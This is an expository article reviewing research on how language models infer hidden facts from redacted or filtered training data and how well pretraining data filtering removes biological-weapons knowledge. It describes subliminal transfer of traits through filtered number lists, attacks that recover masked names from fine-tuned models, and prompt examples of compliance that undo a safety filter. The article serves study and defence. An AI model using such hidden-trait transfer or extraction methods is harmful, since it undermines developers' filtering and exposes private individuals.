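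After GPT-3.5 rewrote the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8 points higher than GPT-3.5 at inferring information from it, so a developer who tested the text only with GPT-3.5 would have overestimated the protection. The rewriting still lowered Gemini's score by 20 points, compared with 17 for GPT-3.5. On a second set of invented comments, stronger models had almost no advantage after GPT-3.5's rewriting. Strong models seem to rely largely on the same clues that weak models notice.

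Accuracy remains high. Yan and colleagues calculate that an attacker guessing at random would be right about 14% of the time on SynthPAI, and the stronger models were right more than 40% of the time even after GPT-4o had rewritten the comments. Their refined loop reduced this to about 34%. An attacker who knew the most common answers would beat 14% without reading anything, so the text improves accuracy by somewhat less than the gap suggests.

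These tests also give the reader only the rewritten text. A former colleague may recognise a story that GPT-4 does not, and an agent with web access can look for a published paper that matches an interview. Staab and colleagues say that their method offers no guarantee against a more capable reader or one with background knowledge. Writers can use better models in the rewriting loop as they arrive, but only on text they have not yet published.

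## What models learn from hints scattered across training documents

In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses clues that appeared only in its training data, in separate documents scattered among millions of unrelated ones, whereas in the tests on redacted text the clues were in the prompt.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early demonstration in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. The training text had stated outright that Pangolin speaks German, whereas *Connecting the Dots* tested whether a model can learn something that no document states.

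### The hidden city

The researchers chose a hidden fact $z$, generated training documents $d_1, \dots, d_n$ that depend on it, and wrote test questions $Q$ that also depend on it but look nothing like the documents:

$$d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z).$$

Each document gives a little evidence about $z$. The test prompt includes none of these documents, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

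In the best-known version, $z$ was the identity of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers gave each a random code, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its distance and compass direction from 500 known cities. All 500 were at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded it to the nearest 100 km. With five wordings of each question, this made 25,225 examples. They trained ten models, with new codes each time.

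One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. Allowing for the error and the rounding, the true distance could be up to 250 km more or less. The points that far from Sydney form a ring around the spot opposite it on the globe, in the Atlantic south of the Azores, with a radius of about 3,100 km. The ring passes through Paris, but also through Halifax in Canada and Bamako in Mali.

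Another example gave a distance of 11,800 km from Santiago in Chile. The places that fit both distances form a curved strip about 3,500 km long and at most 500 km wide, running from southern Iceland across Britain and France towards Sardinia. A third example giving 3,200 km from Cairo would rule out London and leave a patch a few hundred kilometres across that still contains both Paris and Brussels.

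More distances shrink the patch, because random errors average out here just as they did for Strava's hidden addresses. One error has a standard deviation of about 115 km. With 500 known cities in all directions, the best estimate of the position would be off by only about

$$115 \times \sqrt{2/500} \approx 7 \text{ km}$$

north–south, and as much east–west. No single distance is worth censoring, yet together they leave no doubt about the city.

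GPT-3.5 probably did nothing like this calculation. Training reinforces whatever improves the model's predictions, and treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris improves thousands of them at once, because the model has already learned roughly how far Paris is from other places.

When the researchers asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. As a baseline, the researchers counted how often the models gave the same name for the other codes. A model that ignored the code and picked one of the five cities would score 20%. The models could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. When asked to choose a common food in City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, they put 57% of their probability on the right one.

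The fine-tuned models probably worked out the city during training, rather than memorising only the distances and inferring the city when asked. The researchers tested this by putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and having it answer without writing out any reasoning. It did no better than the baseline.

The models did have some help from a note at the start of every training example and test question, which said that the model worked for a GPS company that gives each city a code. The note revealed that the unknown was a city, whereas models in ordinary training aren't told that there is a puzzle to solve.

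### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks were more abstract. In one, the documents recorded flips of biased coins. It takes at least 122 examples to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were poor at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently assigned the answer "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers used this difference to correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

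In another experiment, each document gave one input to a function with a meaningless name, along with its output. The models could write out the definition of most simple functions, such as $x + 14$, and could work out an input from its output. They struggled with functions that both multiply and add. They were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one hidden function to the output of another, which matters because a dangerous procedure usually has many steps.

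In a harder version without the names, each document showed three input-output pairs from one of two functions, but didn't indicate which function it was or that there were two. Models learned to predict the numbers almost perfectly. They identified the two functions more often than the baseline, but still usually failed.

The parity task is the most worrying for anyone who screens documents one by one. Each hidden variable is 0 or 1, and each document states only whether the sum of several variables is odd or even. If $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$ is odd, four combinations are possible, and $X_1$ is 1 in two of them. A careful reviewer might notice a clue that gives 5 bits of information, but this document alone gives none about $X_1$. Enough such documents together determine every variable. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values 80% probability on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

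GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. On three of them, it was better at inferring the information underlying the training data but no better at predicting the data itself. The researchers could not see how OpenAI had built or fine-tuned either model, so they were cautious about attributing the improvement to model size.

### Which conclusions a model reaches

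Even when the evidence is conclusive, a model may give a more familiar answer. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 models tended to answer Istanbul, even when the training data included Ankara's distances to nearby places in Turkey. They could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French town. The main experiment therefore used only famous cities.

Private individuals have more protection than famous people. If training documents describe an unnamed person's job, illness and home region, a model that has read nothing else about that person has no name to attach to the details, and may wrongly identify somebody better known with a similar life. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a related result by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to give bird names from the nineteenth century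 and found that it then acted as if it came from the nineteenth century in general. Harmless biographical details might likewise point a model towards one historical figure it already knows well.

A model can't work out a fact that nothing else implies. The Gene Ontology is a catalogue of terms for what genes do, each with a numerical identifier. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on some of these identifiers and tested it on others it had previously got wrong. It learned only 5.8% of the others, and nearly all of those were identifiers it had occasionally produced before fine-tuning, when the researchers sampled its answers at random. Because the identifiers are almost arbitrary, fine-tuning probably strengthened faint memories rather than helping the model infer them.

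Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found that models can build on some facts they know but only recite others. They took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a city is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal. After fine-tuning on some of the cities, a model could work out the animal for the rest if it used what it knew about geography. Across eleven models and 70 relations, success depended less on whether the model could recall the original fact than on how easily the fact could be extracted from the model's internal activity with a simple linear formula. A developer therefore can't predict what a model will infer just by testing whether it knows the premises.

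*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to interpret later training data. A company that screens its own fine-tuning data may therefore miss a conclusion that the model can draw only by combining that data with something from pretraining.

Many of the conclusions that models draw from scattered hints will be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and traced both correct and false inferences to the same tendency to associate concepts whether or not one causes the other. These errors offer some protection when the removed information is a dangerous recipe, but a confident false inference that a person committed a crime or has an illness could do as much harm as a true one.

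### Masked names and addresses

In 2023, Lukas, Salem and colleagues measured how well masking protects personal details in training text (*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, already an old model, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, once with the personal details and once with them masked. They then showed each model a sentence with a name missing and tried to recover the name.

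| Attack | Trained on original text | Trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the name with no list of candidates | 18% | 0% |
| Pick the right name from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |

The 1% result matches random guessing among 100 names, but it may overstate how well masking worked, because Lukas and colleagues used the same software to mask the text and to decide what counted as a leak. If the software missed a name, the model could learn and repeat it without affecting the score. They cite tests in which such software found 84% to 93% of personal details after training on human-labelled examples, and 77% without them.

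They also left out every name that the model could already guess before fine-tuning. In their example, an email greets a masked name and then praises the recipient's homepage, johndoe.com. Leaving out such names made sense for measuring what the model had memorised from the court cases, but it removed the examples in which the rest of the text reveals the name. The 0% is therefore good evidence that masking prevents memorisation, but little evidence about what models learn from redundant signals.

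Later work can seem to contradict it. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, whose title stands for "recollect and rank", concluded that scrubbed training data is not safe. Their attacker holds a masked document and asks the model to repeat it with the gaps filled in. After several tries, the attacker has a list of candidates for each gap and ranks them. Let $L$ be the fine-tuned model's average prediction error on the text with a candidate inserted, and $L_r$ the error of the public model it was built from. The attacker picks the candidate with the lowest score:

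$$C = \frac{L - (L_r + b)}{L_r + b},$$

where $b$ is a constant that the attacker tunes for each type of model. Suppose for simplicity that $b = 0$. A common name might have an error of 2.0 in the public model and 1.8 in the fine-tuned one, for a score of −0.1. If a rare name's error drops from 4.0 to 2.0, it scores −0.5 and wins, because fine-tuning must have made it more likely.

On one dataset, this recovered about 26% of the masked items at the first guess, twice as many as earlier methods. However, the developer in this scenario trains the model on the original text, and only the attacker's copy has masks, so the model was trained on the names and had memorized some of them. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) also studied models trained on the original text. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, they found that even a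 little knowledge of somebody's situation can make it much easier to extract that person's details from a model trained on medical or legal conversations. Both results are a good reason not to publish a masked version of a dataset after training on the original, but they don't show that a model trained on masked text can fill in the masks.

The type of mask probably matters. Lukas and colleagues replaced every detail with the same marker, but some tools replace each person's name with the same code throughout. This keeps the text more useful, because a reader can follow one person from document to document. But the code also gives a model a stable label, like City 50337, to which it can attach every hint about that person.

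### Side effects of removing people

Deleting one person's details from training data can expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. They gave the model 25,000 prompts and noted which addresses it produced. Then they deleted those addresses from the data, trained again from the same starting model, and repeated the prompts. The new model produced none of the deleted addresses, but it did produce others that the first model had not. They had to repeat this process for four rounds before no more addresses appeared.

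Training is partly random, so any two runs might reveal different addresses. To account for this, Borkar and colleagues also retrained five models without deleting anything. The models trained after deletions always revealed more new addresses than these five did. The original model had already predicted the newly revealed addresses unusually well, so they were probably close to being memorised from the start.

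Adding more people's addresses to the training data has a larger effect. When the researchers went from a tenth of the addresses to all of them, the model became up to 7.5 times as likely to reveal the original tenth. Some addresses also became extractable long after the model had trained on them, because it later trained on similar ones. For example, training on text about other Johns can make an earlier address beginning with "john.mccarthy" extractable. The researchers found 177 such cases. When they removed the later text that shared a name with the address and repeated that stretch of training, only 10 of the addresses were still extractable.

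In all these cases the exposed address was still in the training data, so this is also memorisation. A developer who retrains a model to honour one person's deletion request should still test whether it outputs other people's details.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Filtering can fail when another model wrote the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing more than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. The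 student says "cat" far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the student has parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where the small change $\Delta$ produces the love of cats. On number prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student learns to copy the teacher by reducing the squared difference, one training step of size $\eta$ changes its parameters by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. To see whether this points the same way as $\Delta$, multiply the two together:

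$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta \, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers never moves it away from the teacher's other behaviors, and usually moves it closer. This argument doesn't hold if the student starts from different parameters, because the same change in outputs may then require quite a different change in parameters.

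Experiments mostly find that a student model picks up a teacher's preference more reliably when both come from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of student models on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal. When student and teacher came from the same small Pythia model, the student developed a stronger preference than every comparison student in 97% of runs, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random parameters and read their training data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, typically by less than one point, though the largest effect was 61 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from different families.

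Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, but Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small model without LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was sensitive to the prompt. One student model chose wolves 50% of the time, up from 9%, but only 20% of the time when the opening instruction called it ChatGPT instead of Qwen.

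Part of the effect came from how often each number occurred in the teacher model's lists. When the researchers replaced the lists with random numbers that kept those frequencies, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models, and at most 36% in another family of models. So the filter had removed every sign of the preference that a person would recognise but left a statistical trace, much like the trace of race in X-rays. Filtering ordinary prose by its meaning doesn't solve this either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that student models picked up a preference from a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and almost as strongly from paraphrases of text that contradicted the preference.

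The effect matters most to a company that trains one version of a model on another version's output. Such a company should check the teacher model as well as the text it produces. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identifies and blocks the transferred traits without harming performance on the intended task. But the argument from shared parameters doesn't apply to text that people wrote. The experiments also transferred tendencies, such as a liking for an animal, and don't show that a student model can recover a deleted name or recipe from a list of numbers.

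### Hints at a realistic density

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on data that researchers built for the purpose, so it may not apply to real secrets. In fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 saw 5,045 examples about each hidden city and nothing else. Hints about a real secret would be few, inconsistent and buried in trillions of words about other things. *Connecting the Dots* acknowledged this in 2024 and judged that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake.

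Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) came closer to real conditions in *Latent Taxonomies*. They invented eight creatures with made-up names and arranged them in a family tree that no document described. Creatures on the same branch shared properties, and the closest pairs shared the most. They then resumed the ordinary pretraining of several public models, with sentences about the creatures making up about 2% to 4% of the text.

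One creature in a pair also had a property that the text never mentioned for its partner. If the model had inferred the tree, it should rate the partner as more likely to have this property than to have properties of distant creatures, and it did. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties, so that nothing indicated which creatures belonged together. So models can infer an unstated pattern during something close to ordinary pretraining, without being told to look for one.

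But the model gradually lost the pattern after the sentences stopped halfway through the experiment and it trained on other text. With the same amount of data, larger models also inferred less than smaller ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that large models memorise individual facts so quickly that learning the pattern behind them becomes less necessary. The finding about size is somewhat at odds with GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, but the largest model here had only 7 billion parameters and the tasks were different. Models inferred more after longer general pretraining.

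Even 2% of a training set the size of Beam's would be about 480 billion tokens, all consistent and all about eight creatures. A private person whose name a developer has deleted might appear in a few dozen documents, many of which the model is trained on once. A well-studied virus appears in thousands of papers that refer to one another, so a developer who removes only the most dangerous papers leaves far more information about the virus than the model would have about that person.

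## Training a model without a whole field of knowledge

A developer worried about what a model could infer from papers on a virus can remove far more than the most dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biological threats, training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some of them after deleting about one in twelve training documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in questions about the deleted subject. On tests of general ability, they did about as well as a model trained on all the documents.

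### One document's path through the filter

The researchers defined the subject using WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts. The questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, so researchers can discuss their results openly. The test comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics and 66,360 papers on general biology.

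The researchers used a language model to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the papers on threats. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178.

About 92% of documents contained fewer than two terms on the list and went straight into the training data. A school leaflet that tells children to cover their coughs so they don't spread pathogens, and later mentions coronaviruses, would not have gone straight in, because "pathogens" and "coronaviruses" are both on the list.

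Under the researchers' "strong filter", that is enough to delete the leaflet. The "weak filter" passes it to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the labelled examples of unwanted knowledge were scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the subject in other kinds of text. The classifier reads the leaflet in chunks and estimates the probability that each contains unwanted knowledge. The leaflet stays only if every chunk scores below 0.0105, a very cautious threshold of about 1%.

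The models trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and worked questions. The strong filter used only the list in both stages. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the first stage, or about 35 million, and 9.36% from the second. The weak filter also used only the list in the first stage, but it used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models' training repeated a few documents. Filtering would have added less than 1% to the computing needed for training even if the classifier had been used in both stages.

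Much of the deleted text was harmless. Even the weak filter removed a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a forum question about making software hard to reverse-engineer.

It is harder to know how much the filters missed. In a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch. But the list had already flagged every web page in that set, so the test could not show whether it missed pages that discussed the subject in other words.

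### What the filtered models no longer knew

Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of knowledge when people or models can guess the answers. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the options without the question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly and used the other 868.

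They also made a fill-in version, in which the model sees the question without the options. The researchers work out how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation of the question. For a question $x$ and an answer $a$, the score is

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t \log q(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives each token and $|a|$ is the length of the answer, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This format suited 1,076 of the questions.

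The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on either biology test.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, fill-in | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

With 1,076 questions, chance typically shifts a score by about 1.3 points, so both fill-in results are consistent with guessing. The general tests cover school and university subjects, physical common sense, and predicting how a passage or everyday situation continues. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores on that test rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers gave models extra training on multiple-choice questions, so the weak filter's higher average is little evidence that filtering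 improves a model.

The filtered models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions, probably because a model that sees all the options can compare them. But they did little better than the 33% a model would score by ruling out one wrong option on every question and guessing among the other three.

Knowing general biology is often enough to rule out an option. One of the 405 questions set aside was what an enzyme called RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does in influenza viruses. Anyone who knows what a polymerase is could choose the right answer, which is that it copies the virus's RNA. A question stayed in the test if even one of the three larger models failed to guess it, so many of the remaining questions probably contain weaker clues of the same kind.

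A failed experiment supports this explanation. The researchers had Claude rewrite the papers on biological threats to contain false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers, hoping to weaken their knowledge of the subject further. The models' test scores often went up instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with the language of biology, and so better at using clues in the questions.

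They also checked whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice tests. Training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about 2 points each, but the gap of about 10 points between them remained.

The filtered model scored at chance on the fill-in test, but the unfiltered model scored only 11 points higher. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 46% on the same questions. The experiment is good evidence that filtering stopped a small model from learning the little it would otherwise have learned, but weaker evidence about how filtering would affect a model that would have learned much more.

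### Anthropic's filter

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month of 2025. They first compared six ways of recognising material on weapons of mass destruction, from matching names on a list to asking a large language model.

They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones. They graded every classifier except the name-matching one by its F1 score, which is high only if the classifier catches most of the harmful documents and flags few harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the best classifier, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but it would have cost too much to run on the whole training set. They instead used a much smaller model they had trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

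Chen and colleagues also had Sonnet recheck what the small model flagged. This should have made the filter more precise, but the language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. They think that real training documents may differ too much from the invented ones used to grade the classifiers. A developer who tests a filter only on labelled examples could therefore choose the wrong filter.

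To measure the effect of filtering, they trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with the filter and one without. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx \frac{1}{3}$$

of what the model had gained over guessing. Scores on prose, computer code, general knowledge, and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. The results for mathematics were noisier, with some thresholds improving them and others making them worse. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, the main cost was in harmless chemistry and biology.

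By the same calculation, the strong filter in O'Brien and colleagues' study removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice test, and the weak filter removed 50%. The two studies' results are therefore closer than "a third" and "down to chance" make them seem, and much of the apparent difference comes from the fill-in format. The comparison is rough because the models, filters and questions differed.

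### The open-book test

A model can fail a biology question because it lacks a fact or because it can't understand the biology. To tell these causes apart, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on the filtered subject. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, a non-expert would find hard, and anyone could answer after reading the abstract.

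The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. They therefore lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage and use it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap exists because the best answers combine the passage with knowledge already in the model's parameters.

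Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this kind of result a year earlier, when they argued that removed knowledge can come back through the prompt. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the model without the forbidden material, and $\hat X$ the forbidden questions, their claim is that with a suitable prompt

$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X) \approx M(\hat X).$$

They concluded that developers must also screen what users ask and what the model answers. The open-book test supports the simplest version of the claim, in which the prompt contains the missing fact. Their bomb example would require reasoning because the prompt doesn't contain the recipe, while the open-book questions mostly require careful reading.

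O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training that disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the unwanted subject comes up. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did badly even when given the abstract, so the two methods address different weaknesses. Further training on the removed material can restore the lost performance, although filtering withstands this better than methods applied after the main training.

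The importance of the open-book result depends on how much a model helps an attacker by reading documents the attacker already has. The 2025 study described this help as probably small, but O'Brien had abandoned that view by autumn 2026.

### Precise knowledge and propensities

Filtering has worked less well when developers wanted to change how a model behaves. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum full of abuse. They gave the models prompts likely to bring out toxic language and used an automatic tool to score the replies for toxicity from 0 to 100.

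Before any correction, the model trained only on clean text was less toxic than the model with 10% of its text from 4chan, scoring 41 against 50 on one set of prompts. The researchers then applied steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen direction while it writes. Gentle steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 16. Even strong steering lowered the clean model's score only to 20, and it did more damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

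Li and colleagues think that a model needs a clear internal concept of toxicity before it can be steered away from toxicity, and that a model trained on little toxic text has only a vague one. Their finding that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recognised toxic text more accurately in the 4chan model supports this. Adding 4chan text beyond 10% made the steered models more toxic again.

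*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a filter for harmful web text in general, which used language models to rate how unsafe each document was. O'Brien and colleagues tested a filtered and an unfiltered model from that project, both also trained to follow instructions. They graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and correctly the model complied. The filter seemed to help only when the prompt contained no examples of compliance with other harmful requests. Without such examples, the filtered model scored 0 and the unfiltered one 0.16. With them, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the unfiltered one 0.67.

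O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and propensities would explain the contrast. A model can pick up a way of behaving from a few examples in the prompt, but it can't produce a precise fact it has never encountered just by changing how it behaves.

The results in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) also fit this explanation. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained models to suppress a capability, then trained new models to imitate their outputs. The new models learned the wanted behaviour but not the suppressed capability. The new models started from random parameters, unlike the student models that picked up a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers.

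*No Safe Dose* (2026) measured how often image generators produce unsafe pictures when trained only on pictures that four automated judges had all rated safe. About 14% of the generators' output was still unsafe. The judges may have missed some unsafe pictures, or the generators may have combined harmless elements into harmful scenes. Further training on attractive pictures, again all rated safe, increased the unsafe share, perhaps because it made the generators generally more capable.

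The distinction between facts and tendencies is plausible, but these studies don't isolate it, because they also differ in model size, type of filter and measure of success. In the biology experiment, the strong filter removed 35 million documents from the first stage alone, most of them probably harmless, along with a great deal of neighbouring biology. It may have worked because it removed the few documents that stated the answers, or because it also removed material from which a model could have inferred them, so the experiment doesn't show that precise facts come from a small set of documents. A better test would filter a set of facts and a tendency out of the same training data, delete similar amounts of text for each, and compare what the model could still do.

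Many dangerous abilities also fall between the two categories. Working out why an experiment failed, for example, takes some precise facts and a general ability to reason about causes. WMDP-Bio was not designed to measure that ability, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly measure whether a model could help someone cause harm.

### Recall and reasoning

The fill-in test shows that a small model could not recall the answers. It leaves open whether a model that reasons better could derive them after training on the same filtered data.

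In the family example, a deletion hid a target $k$ only if $k$ lay outside $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$, everything that follows from the remaining facts. Let $\Omega_n(K \setminus U, R)$ be the part of it that one can reach in at most $n$ steps. A recall question mostly tests the case $n = 0$, where the model either has the fact or doesn't. The models in this experiment had no training in working through problems at length, and the test scored their answers directly, without letting them write out any reasoning. Their failure is therefore compatible with

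$$k \notin \Omega_1(K \setminus U, R) \quad \text{but} \quad k \in \Omega_{10}(K \setminus U, R),$$

in which case a model that could reliably take ten steps would recover the target from the same data.

For example, a small model trained without the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational might do no better than chance, while a stronger one could rebuild the proof from the arithmetic left in its training data. Researchers who filter biology data likewise keep as much ordinary biology and chemistry as they can, and count it as a success when scores on those subjects hold up. But that knowledge supplies many of the premises a strong reasoner would need to infer what was removed.

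There is a hint of this in the results for the 405 questions set aside as guessable. The model with the strong filter still scored 49% on them and the one with the weak filter 57%, compared with 73% for the unfiltered model. Some of the correct answers must have come from tricks such as choosing the longest option, but others may have come from general biology, as in the polymerase example. It was right to exclude these questions from a test of what the models had learned, but they would be more useful in a test of what models can work out, if someone first removed the cues that make such tricks work.

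Filtering is likely to work better for some of the other questions, no matter how well a model reasons. Several are about what researchers observed in a particular experiment. General principles may narrow the possibilities, but the result depended on how the organisms behaved, so a model that has read no account of it would have to guess or repeat the experiment. A model could more easily infer why a standard technique includes a certain step, since the reason often follows from textbook chemistry.

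The later studies don't settle the matter either. Rathi and Radford compared filtered models of several sizes, but according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), their largest had 1.8 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as the models in the biology experiment. To test derivation directly, researchers would need a filtered model that is good at reasoning. They could let it think at length without access to documents, then ask it one set of questions that experts judge derivable from the remaining data and another that depends on deleted experimental results. If filtering removes facts but leaves the means of deriving them, the model's accuracy should recover on the first set and stay near chance on the second.

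## Whether more capable models are harder to keep ignorant

The filtered models in the biology experiment had 6.9 billion parameters, and the strongest models of 2026 are far larger and much better at reasoning. If filtering works less well as models improve, those results will soon be out of date. Direct measurements so far favor filtering. When Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, the larger the filtered model was, the further it fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

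### Medicine removed word by word

Models this small can't do anything dangerous enough to measure, so Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data and tried to keep biology. A developer might similarly try to remove knowledge of biological weapons and keep related science. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and the study of viruses as medicine, but not animal behaviour or casual mentions of body parts.

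The researchers tried filtering whole documents and filtering single tokens. The document filter deletes any page that a classifier labels medical. The token filter classifies each token in context, because a word like "virus" may come from a page about computers. It replaces medical tokens with a placeholder, and the model isn't trained to predict what was there. One page in their data praises hydroponic farming for saving water, then mentions E. coli and salmonella. The token filter can remove the few medical words and keep the rest of the page, while the document filter has to keep or delete all of it.

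To compare the two methods, they trained 521-million-parameter models after removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than the other method did.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and did not affect their scores in other subjects. On open-ended answers to ordinary health questions, it cut their correctness scores to roughly a tenth, and one filtered model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

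### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measured the damage as a compute slowdown, which is the factor by which filtering wastes the computing spent on training. Suppose a filtered model trained for 30 days predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained on the same machines for one day. The slowdown is then 30. In general, if a filtered model trained with compute $C$ does as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with compute $C_0$, the slowdown is

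$$S = \frac{C}{C_0}.$$

To find $C_0$, they trained unfiltered models of several sizes, plotted their prediction error on medical text against compute, and read off the compute at which the curve reached the filtered model's error. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token filtering.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. With a slowdown of 30, the 1.8-billion-parameter model matches an unfiltered model about $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ times smaller, or about 330 million parameters. With a slowdown of 7,000, it matches one of about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the 7,000 probably comes from extending the curve beyond the measured points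 and is less certain than the 30.

The measure also favours token filtering. A model never trained to predict medical words will predict them badly, even if it has learned some medicine from the words around them. Both kinds of filter brought scores on the two medical exams close to chance, so the difference between them looked much smaller there.

### Errors in the filter

The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random to test how much such errors matter. When errors were rare, a small increase made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less and less effect. GPT-2 had learned basic French from a few quoted fragments, so it makes sense that a model can learn a lot from the small amount of text a filter misses.

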